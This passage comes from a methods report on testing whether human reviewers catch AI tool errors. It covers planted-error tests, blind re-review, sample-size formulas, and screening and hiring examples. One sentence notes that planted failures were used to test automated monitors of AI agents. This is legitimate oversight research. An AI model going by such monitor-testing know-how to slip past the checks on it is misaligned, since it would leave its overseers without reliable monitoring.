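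Six of the radiologists later read all 100 examinations, half of which contained cancer, in a laboratory session. They missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in ordinary work, so those images contained enough information for a careful reader to detect the cancer. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But a second reading of this kind can help a case study distinguish errors that reviewers overlooked from errors that nobody could have detected.

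The study tested whether radiologists found cancers, not whether they noticed a wrong AI output. To test whether reviewers notice wrong outputs, a case study needs past cases in which the organisation's own tool made a mistake, shown with the original wrong output. It should also include some cases with correct outputs, or reviewers may learn to assume that the output is wrong in every odd-looking file.

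Regulators have begun to suggest similar tests. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. Such tests are still rare, even among AI developers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Apollo Research planted failures to test the automated monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use on AI agents, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind such monitors.

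A planted case must never put a real person at risk. Hiding a correct sepsis warning to see whether a nurse notices the infection would be indefensible. Inventing a patient in a busy emergency department is also a bad idea, because a nurse might look for someone who doesn't exist. For bedside decisions, a hospital can instead replay past warnings in a separate session. Planting works best where people review files or images away from the affected person.

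### Re-reviewing agreements blind

Planted cases show what reviewers can catch, but they may be easier or harder than the errors the tool makes in ordinary use. Researchers should therefore also have qualified people repeat a random sample of ordinary decisions in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. This applies the auditor's method of reperformance to the decisions where rubber-stamping is hardest to detect.

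As in an audit, two re-reviewers should work independently, without seeing the AI output or the original decision. If every file came from a rejected applicant, they could guess the output and the decision, so the researchers should mix in files with other outputs and decisions. A third person can settle disagreements.

If a re-reviewer finds a likely mistake, the organisation must act on it. A hospital has to contact the patient, and an employer should reopen the application before it fills the job. Re-review therefore needs to happen within days or weeks, not at the end of a year-long study.

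### Measuring affected people's influence

An employer could randomly invite half of its applicants to correct or explain their information before it decides. Suppose it invites 200 people, 60 reply, 20 of the replies contain something new and relevant, and eight decisions change as a result. The response rate is 30%, but to measure influence, the employer should compare the eight changed decisions with the number that changed among the people it did not invite, some of whom may have written in anyway.

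Hospitals can stagger a tool's introduction for the same purpose. In *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice*, six hospitals gave patients usual care for three, six or nine months and then added a decision aid for the rest of the year. Researchers studying an AI tool could introduce its estimates and the questions about patients' preferences on different dates, which would show whether the questions alone changed decisions.

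### Choosing cases and tracing decisions

Researchers have to choose workplaces and then decisions within them. Two departments that use the same tool under different conditions make a useful pair, for example one with a daily target and one without. If only the department without a target catches many errors, the tool alone can't explain the result. Studying only the department that managers recommend would show what is possible but not what is usual.

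Within each department, the sample should cover every combination of AI output and final decision. Researchers can then select perhaps a dozen decisions for process tracing, reconstructing each one step by step and checking each step against the competing explanations. A sensible mix would be four decisions in which reviewers caught a planted error, four in which they missed one, and four ordinary agreements.

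For example, a manager puts forward an applicant with a low score. If the log shows that the manager never opened the file, an assessment of the file can't explain the decision. If the manager did open it, an assessment might explain the decision, but so might a favour requested by a colleague. A note written before the decision that mentions a qualification the software overlooked is much stronger evidence of an assessment. Interviewers should speak to the manager within a day or two, before memory fades, and ask how the decision was made before they show the log.

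Although tracing a dozen decisions can't establish how often anything happens, it can explain a surprising statistic, such as a high catch rate in a department with very short review times. The reviewers there may have discussed the cases at a morning meeting that no log recorded.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

If a study tests six unrelated measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. An organisation that wants good news could then report only the measure that appeared to improve.

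Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point to a related danger. Without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The researchers should therefore write down the following before they see any results, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project:

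- the main measure, which will usually be the catch rate
- what counts as a catch, including what happens when a reviewer asks a colleague for help
- the smallest improvement that would matter, and the largest acceptable rise in false overrides
- the number of cases, the end date and the reasons for stopping early
- the groups of cases that they will analyse separately
- what result would count against the tool or the new procedure

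One possible rule is to conclude that participation has increased only if the catch rate rises by at least ten percentage points and the false override rate rises by no more than one point. The researchers should also be able to conclude that the data can't separate the explanations.

### A hospital example

A breast-screening service has 15 radiologists and software that marks suspicious areas on each image. The service plans to change the screen so that radiologists record their own assessment before the marks appear. Every examination already has a signature, so the sign-off rate can't rise. The service wants to know whether radiologists will catch more of the cancers that the software fails to mark.

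The researchers collect old examinations in which the software missed a cancer that was visible in retrospect and that a biopsy later confirmed. They count a catch only when the radiologist recalls the woman for further tests and marks the cancer's location, because a recall alone could have been for some other reason.

They begin with a pilot of 50 planted errors, and the radiologists catch 30. The catch rate, *p*, is 60%. The usual approximate 95% interval for *n* cases is:

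*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 0.14, so the interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. The pilot rules out near-total neglect, but the service can't tell from it whether its radiologists catch half of these cancers or nearly three-quarters.

Detecting a change takes more cases. Suppose the service wants to be able to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% power, which means that it would detect a true rise of this size four times out of five. The number of planted errors needed in each period is:

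*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The two catch rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives (1.96 × √0.5 + 0.84 × √0.48)² ÷ 0.04, or about 97 planted errors per period. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 50% to 60%, would take about 388.

The formula treats every result as independent, but ten results from one radiologist resemble each other more than ten results from ten radiologists. The intra-reviewer correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. If each radiologist sees *m* planted errors, the service should multiply the sample by:

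1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten errors per radiologist and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, which raises the number needed from 97 to about 141. The 15 radiologists give 150, which is enough. The correlation is a guess until the pilot provides an estimate. Using the same radiologists in both periods may reduce the number needed, because each person serves as their own comparison, but it would be unwise to count on this.

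The planted errors will differ in difficulty, so the researchers split them at random between the two periods. If a second service keeps the old screen throughout, they can also estimate how much the catch rate would have changed without the new screen. That comparison needs roughly twice as many planted errors at each service in each period, because chance now affects four catch rates instead of two.

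Most of the following safeguards come from Evans and colleagues. The daily check, the workload limit and the plan for poor results are additions for routine use.

1. An ethics board approves the study, and the radiologists consent to receiving planted cases without knowing when they will appear.
2. The researchers copy examinations of women whose diagnosis is already settled. They replace names, dates of birth and reference numbers but keep the year of birth, which a radiologist needs.
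3. A hidden label stops the hospital's systems from issuing an official report, letter, appointment or bill. The software tells the radiologist about the test if they try to recall the invented patient.
4. Someone outside the reading team holds the full list and checks each day that no planted case has entered a real patient's record.
5. The service stops planting cases when real patients are waiting too long.
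6. The researchers agree in advance what they will do if one radiologist misses so many cancers that real patients may be at risk.

Suppose the radiologists catch 60 of 150 planted errors with the old screen and 90 of 150 with the new one. The rise is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 33 after allowing for the correlation. If reading takes slightly longer and the radiologists recall no more healthy women than before, the results fit the participation column of the prediction table. If they recall twice as many healthy women, they may only have become more cautious.

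### A hiring example

An employer's software gives 450 applicants a low score. One manager signs off all 450 decisions and selects three of the applicants for interview. The log shows that the manager opened 45 of the files. The pattern resembles what the ICO found in its recruitment inquiry, but the log doesn't show whether anyone lost a fair chance.

The employer draws 90 of the 450 files at random. Two experienced recruiters, who can't see the scores or the manager's decisions, judge each applicant against the requirements the employer had set before advertising the job. They find nine who should have gone forward. Nine out of 90 is 10%, which implies about 45 suitable applicants among the 450. If the three whom the manager put forward were all suitable, the manager caught 3 of about 45 wrong scores:

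| Measure | Result | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with the manager's sign-off | 450 of 450 (100%) | Formal compliance |
| Files opened | 45 of 450 (10%) | At most, how many the manager examined |
| Suitable applicants put forward | 3 of about 45 (7%) | Whether judgment corrected the tool |

The 7% is uncertain because it rests on only nine files. Using a method that works for small proportions, the 95% interval for the share of suitable people runs from about 5% to 18%, or 24 to 81 of the 450. The manager's catch rate would then be between about 4% and 12%. Even the upper figure is poor, so the employer doesn't need a larger sample to know it has a problem.

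The recruiters' mistakes could matter as much as chance. Suppose they recognise 90% of suitable applicants but also pass 5% of unsuitable ones. They would pass nine in a sample of 90 if only about 26 of the 450 applicants were suitable, and the manager's catch rate would be about 11%. A second recruiter is worth the expense because, when few applicants are suitable, even a small error rate can change the results substantially.

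The next step is to find out why the manager missed so many. If the 45 opened files were typical, they contained four or five suitable applicants, and the manager put three of them forward. The manager then judged fairly well but opened too few files. If the manager had picked out the most promising files, those 45 might have contained 15 suitable applicants, and three would be a poor result. The recruiters can find out which happened by re-reviewing all 45. About nine will already be in the random sample, so this adds only about 36. More time would help in the first case, while in the second the manager may need clearer criteria or training.

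To test a remedy, the employer could use a redesigned screen for a random half of the low-scored applicants in the next round. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 7% to 40% would take about 25 suitable applicants in each half. If 10% are suitable, the recruiters would have to re-review about 500 files to find these 50. Planting 25 invented applications in each half would take less work, but the employer would have to remove them before allocating interviews so that none took a real applicant's place.

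### Gaming and behaviour under observation

People who know that managers judge them by a number may find ways to improve it without doing the work better. Reviewers might warn each other about planted files or learn that invented applicants never have a phone extension. They might also override more outputs as a precaution. Employers encourage the opposite mistake when they set productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance. Gaube and colleagues list such targets among the conditions that undermine oversight.

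To make gaming harder, researchers can replace the planted cases regularly, report false overrides next to every catch rate, and compare planted cases with the natural errors found in blind re-review. At the end, they can ask reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If the guesses are much better than chance, the catch rate is unreliable.

Reviewers may also take more care because they know about the study. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall. Announcing that testing has begun could have the same effect. If the announcement comes before the baseline, the two periods are comparable, although both catch rates may be higher than normal. Researchers can check for this by including some files from the months before anyone knew about the study in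 the blind re-review.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when 2% of images contain a target instead of 50%, people find a smaller share of the targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. The figures from Evans and colleagues suggest that expert radiologists have the same difficulty.

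A study that plants too many errors will therefore overestimate how well people do in ordinary work. In the screening example, suppose the radiologists make 36,000 readings in six months and 0.5% involve cancer. Adding 150 planted cancers raises that share only to about 0.9%. But if the software misses a tenth of cancers, the ordinary readings contain 18 such misses, and planting raises the number to 168. The comparison between the two screens is still fair if the service plants errors at the same rate in both periods, but the catch rate itself may be too high.

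Planting errors at a lower rate makes the study longer. If 1% of cases contain a planted error, a study that needs 141 planted errors requires 14,100 cases. Fifteen reviewers who each handle 40 cases a day would need about 24 working days. One manager who handles 30 a day would need 470 working days.

Planted cases can also improve performance. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the fictional threats that airports insert into luggage X-rays make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely receive. Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. When students also saw extra displays with feedback, either half or all of which contained a T, they found more of the Ts in ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit applied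 mainly to targets resembling the planted ones, and that it came from expecting targets more often rather than from the feedback.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted test images with double reading in the laboratory. They found that people's threshold for reporting a tumour shifted, but found no convincing evidence that people got better at telling tumours from healthy tissue.

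Planting errors during a study can change how reviewers work as well as measure how well they catch mistakes. The researchers should vary the errors and, if they can, leave at least one group of reviewers without planted cases. Blind re-review can then show whether reviewers who receive planted errors also catch more natural errors than those who don't. An organisation might reasonably keep planting errors permanently, as airports do.

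### Privacy and cost

A study of participation can turn into surveillance of the reviewers. Airports use their test images to assess individual screeners, and in the United States those who fall below a monthly standard must take further training. That may be justified when a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. In most offices and clinics, individual scores from ten planted cases are too uncertain to support decisions about someone's job. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average has about a 17% chance of catching four or fewer out of ten.

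Reviewers should know what the study records, who can see it and when the researchers will delete it. An outside researcher can hold the key that links names to results and give managers only team-level figures. Eye tracking and webcam recordings are rarely worth the intrusion, because gaze poorly predicted whether reviewers caught errors in the experiments described earlier. The organisation should agree these limits with staff representatives before the baseline begins, since reviewers who expect punishment have more reason to game the test.

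Cost depends mostly on people's time. Re-reviewing 90 files at ten minutes each takes 15 hours, or 30 if two recruiters each review every file. Reading 150 planted mammograms at two minutes each takes five hours, but finding suitable cases and keeping them out of hospital records takes much longer. Evans and colleagues called their procedure "a challenging ad hoc process", though they thought a hospital could make it routine.

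Langer and colleagues add that such tests require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that an organisation may have to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. They worry about the burden on small businesses and suggest starting with a checklist, then testing only if its results are unclear. This approach is sensible for low-risk decisions but too lenient for dismissals or diagnoses, because good conditions for review don't prove that reviewers catch errors. Software vendors and trade associations could reduce this burden by supplying planted cases for many small organisations to share.

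### A minimum version for a small organisation

A small employer or clinic can learn a good deal without sites to stagger or a statistician. It needs about a day and a half of staff time each quarter, once someone has prepared the test cases:

| Measure | Smallest useful version |
|---|---|
| Speed | Median time per case, and the number of cases too quick for anyone to have read the file |
| Formal compliance | Share of decisions with the required sign-off |
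| Natural errors | Blind re-review of 25 random agreements, mostly from the outcome that does people most harm |
| Catch rate | Ten planted errors, using mistakes the tool has really made |
| False override rate | Ten planted cases with correct outputs |
| Affected people's influence | How many people received a usable notice, how many replied, and how many decisions changed |

Someone other than the usual reviewer has to re-review the cases, perhaps a manager from another branch or a partner organisation. If the organisation decides only 60 cases a quarter, reviewers would notice 20 planted ones. The organisation should plant one or two a month and add up the results over a year, or test reviewers in a separate session and treat that session's catch rate as an upper estimate.

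Ten planted errors are too few to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 70%, but enough to reveal a very low one. If reviewers catch none of the ten, the true rate is probably below about 30%, and the organisation should find out why before it processes another batch. If they catch six, it should keep collecting results. Forty planted errors over a year would narrow the 95% interval around a 60% catch rate to about 15 percentage points either side.
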